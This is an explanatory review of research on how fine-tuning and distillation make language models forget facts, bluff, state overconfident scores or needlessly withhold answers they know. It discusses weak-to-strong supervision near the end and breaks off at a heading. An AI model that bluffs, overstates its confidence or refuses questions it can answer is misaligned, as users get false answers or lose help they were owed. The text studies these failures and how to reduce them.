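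The new results agreed with the earlier one. In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. In the smallest model, it dropped from about 64% to 43% on maybe-known facts.

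Kaplan and colleagues could prevent most of this loss. Their main method is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is an earlier snapshot of the student, with no privileged context. They train the model for one pass on known facts and save the snapshot. For the rest of training they use the loss

task loss + λ × KL(snapshot ‖ student),

where the second term measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the snapshot's, and λ sets its weight. The smallest model then lost only about 2 points on the held-out facts. It still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning.

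Limiting how much the network's weights changed worked much less well than limiting how much its outputs changed. The best weight-based method ended at 83% on the held-out facts, against 91% for self-distillation. Developers who don't need the model to learn the new facts can instead update only its attention layers, which move information between words. The smallest model then learned 1% of the unknown facts but kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. In the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict the updates further, to a single component of the attention layers.

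They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's training data, which contains ordinary instructions rather than isolated facts. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard fine-tuning, 1.7 points under self-distillation and 0.9 points when only the attention layers changed. The test had only 229 questions, so the 7.4-point drop is about 17 answers.

### Three explanations for the lost facts

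Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the cause of the forgetting and compared three accounts.

The first possible cause of the forgetting is cloned answering, a model's learned habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan and colleagues trace this idea in part to Schulman's lecture. They reason that if this habit is responsible, all unknown facts should cause a similar amount of forgetting, whatever the names in them look like.

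Another possibility is limited capacity. A network can hold only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones as it fills up. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds.

The last explanation is interference. A network represents similar things in similar ways, so storing a fact about one town also changes what it produces for towns with similar names. If interference is the cause, the damage should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

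To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions had the same wording in both cases, and the model learned all the new facts. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones. When the names were codes, accuracy fell by 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

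Replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of code made it less like a real name and reduced the loss of accuracy. With 10,000 new facts, the model's accuracy fell by 10.3 points for the full names, 7.2 and 3.8 points for names with one or two pieces replaced, and 2.1 points for the codes. The base model's internal representations of these names followed the same order in their similarity to those of real cities (0.71, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.45, where 1 means identical direction). Kaplan and colleagues measured this similarity before fine-tuning, so the training did not produce it.

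These results are strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the forgetting, since a million coded facts should take up about as much room as a million named ones. They are also evidence against cloned answering as the cause, because the coded facts trained the model to answer without a stored fact just as often as the named ones did.

Kaplan and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the interference. They treat the network's memory as a table that links a vector for each subject (its key) to a vector for its answer. Training on a new fact *j* changes the score that answer *y* receives for an old subject *h* by

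η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, *u_a* is the vector of the new fact's answer, and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the similarity between the two subjects' keys. Because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. If the keys had no similarity, Milan's score would not change.

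The formula gives the right order for the four kinds of name at 10,000 facts, but it is less convincing when the number of facts varies. It predicts that interference grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old subject. Using the measured similarities, this product is at least 20 times as large for a million codes as for 10,000 name-like places. Yet the codes caused a loss of at most 4 points, and the name-like places about 10. The formula could still be right if most of the similarity between codes and cities is a background that all inputs share. Kaplan and colleagues call their model qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings, but it gets this ordering wrong if the similarities are taken at face value.

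### Erased facts or failed recall?

A model that stops giving a right answer may still have the fact stored. Dang, Hu and colleagues found evidence of this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025). They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught the model the facts about 2,000 of them through further pre-training. They used half of those 2,000 in fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 stayed unknown to the model. They ran most of the experiments on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.2 1B (2024), Qwen 2.5 32B (2024) and Qwen3 8B (2025).

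When every fine-tuning fact of one kind, such as field of study, was new to the model, accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for the test people, whose details the model had already learned. The number of new facts mattered less than whether the model also saw familiar facts of the same kind. Even a few unknown fields of study severely reduced accuracy if the fine-tuning data included no known ones. When it did include known ones, accuracy declined slowly as unknown ones were added and dropped sharply only once they dominated.

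Dang and colleagues also measured how much weight the model's attention layers gave to the person's name as it began its answer. As the share of unknown facts rose, both this weight and accuracy fell. The pattern resembles Kang and colleagues' blind guess. If the name doesn't help the model predict the answer during training, the model can learn to rely on the rest of the question instead, and then it answers badly even about people it knows.

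The effect of training order is the clearest sign that the facts survived. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unknown facts, then on a small batch of known ones that made up 20% of the data. The model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and much more accurate than one trained on the same examples in random order. The final batch contained nothing about the test people, so it could not have retaught their details. At least part of the damage must therefore have been to recall.

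The link to attention is less certain. When Dang and colleagues penalized changes in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy on real-world questions improved even though attention to the names in those questions fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

They also found that training on a reasoning task with unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the names, so the two results are compatible. In both studies, new facts harmed performance most on questions that looked like the training questions.

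### Can a student bluff without forgetting?

The studies differ in which questions they scored, so their results can't all count for or against the same claim.

| Study | Models tested | Questions that determine the result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B (both 2023) | Questions from familiar to unfamiliar, scored as right, wrong or "I don't know" | Bluffing |
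| Gekhman and colleagues, main experiment | PaLM 2-S (2023) | Mostly questions the base model could answer | Forgetting |
| Gekhman and colleagues, with "I don't know" answers | PaLM 2-S (2023) | All test questions, including unknown ones | Bluffing and withholding, combined with some forgetting |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 32B, Llama 3.2 1B (all 2024), Qwen3 8B (2025) | Questions the model could answer before fine-tuning | Forgetting |
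| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B (all 2024) | Questions the base model could answer | Forgetting |

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. By this definition, a student can bluff at every opportunity without hallucinating. In mix (a) of the 100-question example, a student that takes the more likely act bluffs on all 50 questions it can't answer but still correctly answers the 50 it knows.

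Kaplan and colleagues' experiment shows that a copied habit of answering is a poor explanation for why models lose facts they knew. This removes a piece of apparent evidence for Schulman and Goldberg's mismatch argument, because interference now explains Gekhman and colleagues' main result better than a learned habit of fabrication does. But the experiment does not refute the argument, since it provides little evidence on whether a student learns to answer questions whose answers it never knew. Kaplan and colleagues themselves distinguish their subject from hallucinations caused by gaps in pre-training.

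The question-and-answer data could not have revealed a change in bluffing. Every training example had an answer, even in the runs with only known facts, so all the runs taught the model to answer everything. Self-distillation doesn't correct this, because the snapshot has also learned to answer everything. It can still reduce the number of bluffs indirectly by preserving old facts, since a model that forgets a fact and still answers is bluffing.

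It is also doubtful that cloned answering predicts equal damage from names and codes. Under the mismatch argument, a student generalises to similar questions, and "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like "Milan". A student could learn to answer questions about codes regardless of what it knows and still treat cities as before, although the identical wording of the questions makes this less likely. To test this, researchers would need to include abstentions in the training data and then ask about unfamiliar cities and codes.

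The direct evidence for bluffing comes from Kang and colleagues' experiments, with some support from Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" version. Both used models from 2023, and the studies of newer models measured forgetting instead. Both teams also chose which questions received "I don't know", either by testing the student or at random. A real teacher abstains based on its own knowledge. Because that knowledge usually overlaps with the student's, the teacher's abstentions may give the student a better signal than random ones, but a worse signal than abstentions matched to what the student knows.

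## Do students of better-informed teachers bluff more?

Wee and Baghdadi used a larger model to select which training questions should be answered "I don't know", so their study is the most direct test of how a better-informed teacher affects its student.

Wee and Baghdadi used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, as the student and its 13-billion-parameter version as the teacher. They asked both models the same TriviaQA questions. If a model's reply contained an accepted answer, they saved the correct answer as that model's label for the question, and otherwise they saved "I don't know". They then trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on its own labels and another on the 13B model's labels.

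This teacher is honest by design because it abstains on every question it had answered incorrectly. The correct answers in both sets came from TriviaQA's own lists, so the two students differed mainly in which questions they learned to answer and which to decline.

Wee and Baghdadi tested both students on 17,524 new questions after each of five passes through the training data. In the table, "extra attempts" means how many more questions the 13B-taught student answered than the self-taught one.

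| Passes | Wrong answers, self-taught | Wrong answers, 13B-taught | Extra attempts by the 13B-taught student | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 | 1,678 | 1,185 (71%) |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 | 1,359 | 885 (65%) |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 | 888 | 133 (15%) |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 | 2,378 | 871 (37%) |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 | 1,569 | 861 (55%) |

The 13B-taught student gave more wrong answers than the self-taught student every time, 125% more on average. Its lowest count (1,134) was higher than the self-taught student's highest (1,072). Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the knowledge mismatch hypothesis. But they report no repeat runs, and the counts rise and fall sharply between passes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

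### A lower threshold for answering

After one pass, the self-taught student answered 7,880 questions and got 91% of them right. The 13B-taught student answered 1,678 more, and 71% of the additional answers were right. One would expect this from a student with a lower threshold for answering, which would also attempt questions on which it was less confident and get some right and others wrong.

The self-taught student was also a poor standard for judging honesty. The 13B-taught student correctly answered at least 1,185 questions that the self-taught student did not. The self-taught student gave only 675 wrong answers, so it wrote "I don't know" to at least 510 of these questions. Some of the 13B-taught student's right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the self-taught student probably wrote "I don't know" to some questions that the same network could answer, so part of the gap between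 the two students reflects the self-taught student's excess caution.

The threshold for answering can fall without any mismatch. Suppose that LLaMA-7B can't distinguish between 100 borderline training questions, and that it got 50 of them right when Wee and Baghdadi labelled them. Trained on its own labels, it learns to answer such questions with 50% probability. Randomly deleting 20 of the 50 "I don't know" examples raises that probability to 50/80, or 62.5%. Every remaining label still matches whether the model got the question right, but the model will answer more questions and give more wrong answers.

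The 13B model's labels contained fewer "I don't know" responses, and Wee and Baghdadi think this is why its student abstained less. Their experiment lacks a control set with the same share of "I don't know" responses as the 13B model's labels but no mismatch. One could be made by deleting "I don't know" examples from the self-labelled set. If a student trained on that set gave as many wrong answers as the 13B-taught student, the share of abstentions would explain the whole result. Any remaining difference in wrong answers would be due to training the student on answers to questions it could not answer.

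The distinction may not matter much to a developer. A teacher that knows more abstains less, so training on its labels both lowers the student's threshold for answering and creates mismatched examples. Across the five tests, the extra attempts produced 3,935 more right answers and 3,937 more wrong ones, which makes the student less useful wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

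A lower threshold is a less convincing explanation for the third and fourth passes, when only 15% and 37% of the extra attempts were right. Forgetting may have contributed. The 13B model's labels include facts that the student lacked, while the self-labelled set contains few such facts, and Gekhman and colleagues found that a model loses old facts as it gradually learns new ones. The first pass is therefore probably the cleanest measure of bluffing, because little of this learning could have happened by then.

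The effect was also modest in absolute terms. Of the questions that each student failed to answer correctly after one pass, the 13B-taught student declined to answer 87% and the self-taught student 93%. The two LLaMA models are close in size and probably learned many of the same facts. A teacher with far more knowledge might cause more bluffing, but Wee and Baghdadi tested only this pair.

### Imitating ChatGPT

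The developers who imitated ChatGPT in 2023 worked with a much wider gap between teacher and student. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues tested this method by training models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the students competitive with ChatGPT, but in automatic tests the students closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily. They had copied ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference.

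A student in that position is likely to bluff, because it has learned to sound like a model that knows more. But the study did not compare these students with copies trained on answers matched to their own knowledge, so it can't show how many of the false answers came from imitation rather than being ones the base models would have given anyway.

Later students have closed part of the gap on some tests. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of distilling newer models. On-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, from 30% to 46%, compared with the teacher's 66%. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the student stayed at 74%, while the teacher scored 84%. Distillation can therefore improve more than style, but the student still knows less than its teacher, so the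 conditions for mismatch remain.

### A teacher that can see the solution

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied stated confidence using on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher's advantage is its privileged context. They told the model to end every response with a number between 0 and 1 stating its confidence. The model couldn't abstain, so a bluff was a wrong answer with high stated confidence.

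The study used two versions of the method. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher receives a demonstration of a correct response. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), it receives one of the model's own attempts that an automatic checker marked correct. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, including the tokens in the confidence score.

A teacher with a correct solution in its prompt can honestly report near-certainty. The student learns to write the same confidence score without having the solution. The prompts used for SDFT may strengthen this effect, because the demonstration ends with "Confidence: 1.0" and the teacher can copy that line.

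Zhang and colleagues support their account with three propositions, one of which concerns the best estimate the student could report of the teacher's chance of answering correctly. The student answers question *x* correctly with probability μ(x), and the teacher, which also sees the context *z*, does so with probability μ_T(x, z). Because the teacher's probability varies with *z*, a student that sees only *x* cannot reproduce it exactly. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of μ_T(x, z) over *z*, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this average equals μ(x), the student's own success rate.

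On its own, this result implies that a student that learned the average would report exactly its own success rate and so be perfectly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a guarantee that copying the teacher's confidence will fail, but overconfidence needs a further cause.

Their proposition about selection gives a reason to expect more bluffing. The identity holds only if the contexts are a fair sample of those that could go with the question, but developers choose contexts that help. If a student solves a kind of problem 40% of the time and the teacher solves it 95% of the time with a demonstration, the average that the student copies is 95%. The proof adds little to its premise, which is that the context raises the teacher's success rate above the student's. But this premise describes how developers use the method, and it is enough to predict overconfidence.

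The remaining proposition says that the teacher's responses vary less than those of a model without the context:

H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

*H* measures the spread of the possible responses *A* to the question *X*, and *I* is the conditional mutual information from Hossain and colleagues' formula, here between the response and the context *Z*. This equation describes only the teacher. Zhang and colleagues argue from the training loss that the student's responses narrow too. That loss, reverse KL divergence, heavily penalizes the student for generating anything to which the teacher assigns low probability.

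An example with two equally common contexts shows how this can inflate confidence. The teacher writes "1.0" or "0.8" equally often in one context, and "1.0" or "0.6" equally often in the other. A student that learned the ordinary average would write "1.0" half the time, and its mean stated confidence would be 0.85. Under reverse KL, the student must avoid any number that the teacher never writes in one of the contexts, so it always writes "1.0".

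### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps the teacher's guidance on how to solve the problem but discards its confidence.

1. The student attempts the question several times without the privileged context, and a checker marks each attempt.
2. The share of correct attempts becomes the confidence target. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.75.
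3. The training program writes this number over the confidence score in the student's response and over the one in the teacher's prompt.
4. Distillation continues as before.

The confidence score comes last, so replacing it barely changes the training signal for the earlier reasoning. The program remeasures the success rate during training, so the target rises as the student improves. With one attempt per question, the target could only be 0 or 1, and the students stayed overconfident, but eight attempts were enough to correct this. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so the remedy needs no extra sampling there. SDFT needs additional attempts during training, but neither version slows the finished model.

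Zhang and colleagues also tried the remedy without a checker, counting an attempt as correct if it agreed with the teacher's answer. This worked nearly as well, but a wrong answer from the teacher would lower the confidence target for correct answers.

The main tests used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, both from 2025, on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. Each cell in the table shows mean stated confidence minus accuracy, both in per cent, so a positive value means overconfidence.

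| Model and test | Before training | SDFT | SDPO | SDFT with remedy | SDPO with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chemistry | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 | 38.2 − 50.0 = −11.8 | 77.0 − 80.3 = −3.3 |
| Qwen3, tool use | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 | 69.9 − 70.6 = −0.7 | 65.2 − 70.9 = −5.7 |
| Olmo 3, chemistry | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 | 52.9 − 44.8 = 8.1 | 86.7 − 64.0 = 22.7 |
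| Olmo 3, tool use | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 | 89.1 − 72.1 = 17.0 | 78.6 − 67.6 = 11.0 |

The remedy reduced the gap in all eight comparisons and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Other researchers have tried to improve calibration by penalizing misplaced confidence during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen3, which reached 66% and 62% accuracy in chemistry, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning without the penalty and 80% after SDPO with the remedy.

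The remedy sometimes overcorrected, leaving models underconfident. Qwen3 trained with SDFT and the remedy answered half of the chemistry questions correctly, but its stated confidence was only 38%. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time, with a stated confidence of roughly 30%. Zhang and colleagues call this low confidence a faithful reflection of the model's limits, but it understates the model's accuracy by almost half.

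### Did distillation make overconfidence worse?

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, ordinary distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight cases, though by less than two points for Qwen3 on tool use. Stated confidence rose every time, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more. This contradicts their written claim that ordinary distillation widens the gap.

The experiment left little room for the gap between confidence and accuracy to grow. Before training, Qwen3's stated confidence in chemistry was already 89.7%, so it could rise by at most 10.3 points. SDFT raised the model's accuracy by 18.1 points, so the gap had to shrink. A base model with well-calibrated confidence would be a fairer test of whether distillation creates overconfidence.

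Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and uses no privileged teacher. They report expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was higher after GRPO than after SDPO in three of the four tests (for example, 0.353 against 0.286 for Olmo 3 in chemistry). Severe overconfidence therefore does not require a teacher that sees solutions, and in these tests such a teacher did not usually produce more of it than GRPO did.

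The evidence for harm is stronger when the student is tested on a kind of task it did not train on, because much of the gain in accuracy then disappears. After Olmo 3 was trained with SDFT on tool use, its confidence in chemistry rose from 83.1% to 90.3% while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%, so the gap between them grew by 8 points. In the other three transfer tests, the gap grew by less than one point. Two of those tested tool use and seem to have had only 68 questions, since every accuracy is a multiple of 1/68, so such small changes mean little.

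The remedy also transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training on chemistry with the remedy, Qwen3 still stated 95% confidence on tool use but got 65% right. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' claim that the student learns a general skill of judging its own uncertainty.

An average gap doesn't show how confident a model was in its wrong answers. After SDFT, Qwen3 stated a mean confidence of 99.6% on tool use and got 32.4% of the answers wrong. Even if it stated 100% confidence in every correct answer, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged at least 98.8%. The same calculation for the untrained model gives a minimum of 91.8%. The trained student made slightly fewer errors, but its stated confidence was almost no help to users in spotting them.

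Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen3 on tool use, the figure fell from 40% to 8.5% after SDFT, largely because almost every answer received the same score. But it rose in six of the eight distilled cases, so distillation does not always destroy the information in the confidence score.

These results show that on-policy distillation can raise accuracy while leaving a large overconfidence gap, and that much of this gap disappears when the confidence target comes from the student's own success rate. This is good evidence that the teacher's confidence is the wrong target, even though the students were already overconfident before they copied it. The results don't support the general claim that on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse.

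Zhang and colleagues also suggest that privileged distillation helps explain overconfidence in leading commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 99.7% confidence on the chemistry questions and got 72% right. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stated 83.8% confidence and got 83.8% right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The developers keep most of their training methods secret, so these differences are weak evidence about the role of distillation.

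### Overconfidence the teacher already had

A student can also inherit overconfidence from an overconfident teacher. Mismatch, by contrast, can create overconfidence even when the teacher's confidence is justified. The wrong answers in Wee and Baghdadi's experiment can't come from copying a teacher's false claims, because the labels contained none apart from occasional errors in TriviaQA. Zhang and colleagues' experiments mix the two causes, because the teacher was a copy of a model that was already 32 to 59 points overconfident.

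*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) provides a clearer case of inheritance. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and the student was a small text classifier with 86 million parameters. The models answered algebra problems with five possible answers, and confidence was the probability a model gave to its preferred answer. The teacher was 74.5% confident on average but only 44.7% accurate. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate.

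Brown and Russell then built a better-calibrated source of answers from the same teacher by training a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity, to predict the correct option. The probe was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. A student that learned from the probe's probabilities was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. Changing the source of the answers reduced the student's overconfidence from about 21 percentage points to 6.

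The probe was also more accurate than the teacher's own output, so calibration was not the only thing that changed. The probe was far more accurate than its student, yet the student's confidence stayed fairly close to its own accuracy. The student learned probabilities over the answers rather than statements about knowledge, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the mismatch argument.

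Suppose a teacher is certain that the answer to one problem is A and the answer to another is B, but the student can't tell the problems apart. If the student copies the teacher's average, its confidence in each answer is only 50%. But if the teacher writes "Confidence: 1.0" after both answers, the average is still 1.0, and the student learns to write that. Mismatch is therefore most likely to create overconfidence when the student copies the teacher's statements of confidence, or its choice between answering and abstaining. A developer who can read the student's probabilities may see uncertainty that the student doesn't state.

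Kang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess, and Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that distillation then passes this habit to the student. On questions that students answered correctly before distillation but not afterwards, Zhan and colleagues found fluent answers that were false or incoherent. But they had deliberately altered the teachers so that copying them would harm the students. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 74% to 26% after such training. This result shows that a teacher can score well and still make its student much less accurate, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary teachers pass on.

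In the same study, Zhan and colleagues found another problem with ordinary, unaltered teachers. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student has written, and a knowledgeable teacher does not always favour the right text. The study compared right and wrong attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at the same questions. On a set of graduate-level questions, the training loss favoured the wrong attempt 60% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The measure adds up differences over every token, so it may partly reflect a preference for shorter attempts. Still, a student can learn wrong answers this way from a teacher that would have answered correctly.

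To separate created from inherited overconfidence, researchers could train copies of the same student on three different teachers. The first two would have the same knowledge, but one would be calibrated and the other overconfident. The third would be calibrated and have knowledge matched to the student's. Comparing the students of the first two teachers would measure inheritance, and comparing the students of the two calibrated teachers would measure the effect of mismatch. Brown and Russell's experiment comes close to the first comparison, and Wee and Baghdadi's to the second.

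The evidence is thinnest for agents that carry out long tasks, where a model copying a better-informed person may fail to stop and ask. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey built around 120 papers, report that whether calibration transfers from large agents to smaller students is still largely untested.

Tests on single questions can't fill this gap, because good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration over a whole task. An agent that is rightly 90% confident at each of ten steps has a 35% chance of getting all ten right if its errors are independent, but a 90% chance if they always occur together. Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that averaging over all the steps could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. A student agent could therefore look well calibrated in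 a short test and still bluff towards the end of a long one.

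## What does a student learn when it knows more than its teacher?

A student that knows more than its teacher can develop two separate faults, one from copying the teacher's honest abstentions and the other from copying the teacher's sincere mistakes.

"I don't know" describes the speaker, so the teacher's true statement becomes false when a student that has the answer repeats it, as in the Breeders' Cup example. A sincere mistake about the world is false whoever states it, but a student that has the right answer also contradicts its own knowledge by repeating the mistake. This happens if the teacher believes that the Han Solo film is *Rogue One* and a student that has "Solo" stored learns to write "Rogue One".

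### Copied abstentions

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) contains the clearest test of copied abstentions. Cheng, Sun and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model from 2023, as the student. They sampled ten of its answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. By this standard, the model knew 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions. In the training data, they paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, and every other question with a fixed sentence saying that it didn't know the answer.

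Cheng and colleagues then built two more training sets in the same way, one based on Mistral-7B-Instruct's knowledge and one on Baichuan2-7B-chat's. Both are chat models about the same size as the student. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7b-chat on each set and tested every copy against the original Llama's knowledge. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

| Source of the training labels | Right answers | Abstained on unknown questions | Withheld | Wrong answers |
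|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 |

After training on its own labels, the student withheld answers to 43% of the questions it knew. This rose to 61% with Mistral's labels and 81% with Baichuan's. Wrong answers became rarer, mainly because the student answered so few questions. With Baichuan's labels, it attempted only about 11%.

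These figures depend on the strict ten-out-of-ten threshold. A question that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so abstaining on it counts as correct. A looser threshold would class some of those abstentions as withholding. The strict threshold also puts more "I don't know" examples into the training data, and Cheng and colleagues found that students abstained more as the share of such examples grew.

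Mismatch with another model can't explain why the student withheld 19.24% when it trained on its own labels. Part of the reason may be that it could not tell questions it always gets right from those it usually gets right, so it learned to abstain on some of both. Every abstention also used the same sentence, and the researchers always took the student's most likely token, which together may have favoured abstaining. Mismatch can therefore account for at most the increase over 19.24%, which was about 8 points with Mistral's labels and 17 with Baichuan's.

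A low loss did not rule out this fault. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on its own labels, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data tended to refuse many questions it knew. They therefore used the final checkpoint, whose rate of such refusals was 10.78%.

### More abstentions or the wrong ones?

Mistral's and Baichuan's labels contained many more abstentions than Llama's own, which Cheng and colleagues say is why the students trained on them refused so often. The experiment has the same weakness as Wee and Baghdadi's, because both the number of abstentions and the questions that received them changed. Cheng and colleagues chart the three models' label shares but don't give the numbers, so a reader can't correct for the difference precisely.

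The accuracy of the remaining answers partly tests whether the extra abstentions only made the student more cautious. If they had, the student should have given up its least certain answers first, and its remaining answers should have become more accurate. But accuracy on attempted questions barely changed. It was 83% with Llama's own labels, 85% with Mistral's and 84% with Baichuan's. With Baichuan's labels, the student gave about 20 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only 4 fewer wrong ones.

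We would expect this result if another model's abstentions are a poor guide to what the student knows. However, the student trained on its own labels may already have dropped its least certain answers, leaving only ones it could not rank any further. Greater caution alone would then produce much the same result. Comparing label sets with equal shares of abstentions would separate the two explanations, as with Wee and Baghdadi's study.

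### Penalising needless abstentions

Cheng and colleagues reduced withholding with a three-step version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses instead of giving it a single text to copy.

1. They fine-tuned the student on half of its own labelled questions.
2. They sampled several responses from this student to each question in the other half.
3. If the question was known, they marked a right answer as better than "I don't know". If it was unknown, they marked "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer.

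DPO directly compares right answers with needless abstentions, which ordinary fine-tuning never does, and it raised the share of right answers from 28.57% to 39.30%. Choosing the best of ten responses with a reward model raised it to 38.37%, and reinforcement learning with the same reward model raised it to 35.90%. None of these methods trained on the test questions, so the extra right answers probably came from knowledge that the fine-tuned student already had but didn't use.

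However, DPO also increased the student's attempts at questions classed as unknown, from 9% to about 16% of the test set. Right answers and correct abstentions together still rose from 75% to 78% of TriviaQA questions, but they fell from 70% to 67% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that the student had not trained on. Preference training had made the student more likely to answer in general, which helps only where it knows enough.

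### A weaker teacher's mistakes

The training answers in these experiments were all correct, so the experiments could not show whether a student copies mistakes. Burns, Izmailov, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied that question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used small models to label data for much larger ones from the GPT-4 family. They wanted to learn how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the small model stood in for the person.

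They first trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy of the large model on the true labels. The student's result is the share of the gap that it recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term on the right is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

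Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when they were close in size to their teachers, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later repeated the language tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model teaching Llama 3 8B and found consistent gains on 21 datasets.

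The students still copied some of their teachers' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues found agreement above that level, so the students must have agreed with some wrong answers. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding it requires the true labels.

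Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues increased this independence with an extra term in the training loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own likelier label)

CE is cross-entropy, the loss used in ordinary fine-tuning, and α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It trains the student partly on its own predictions, so it can help only when those are better than the teacher's. For smaller students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training.

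### Why some errors disappear

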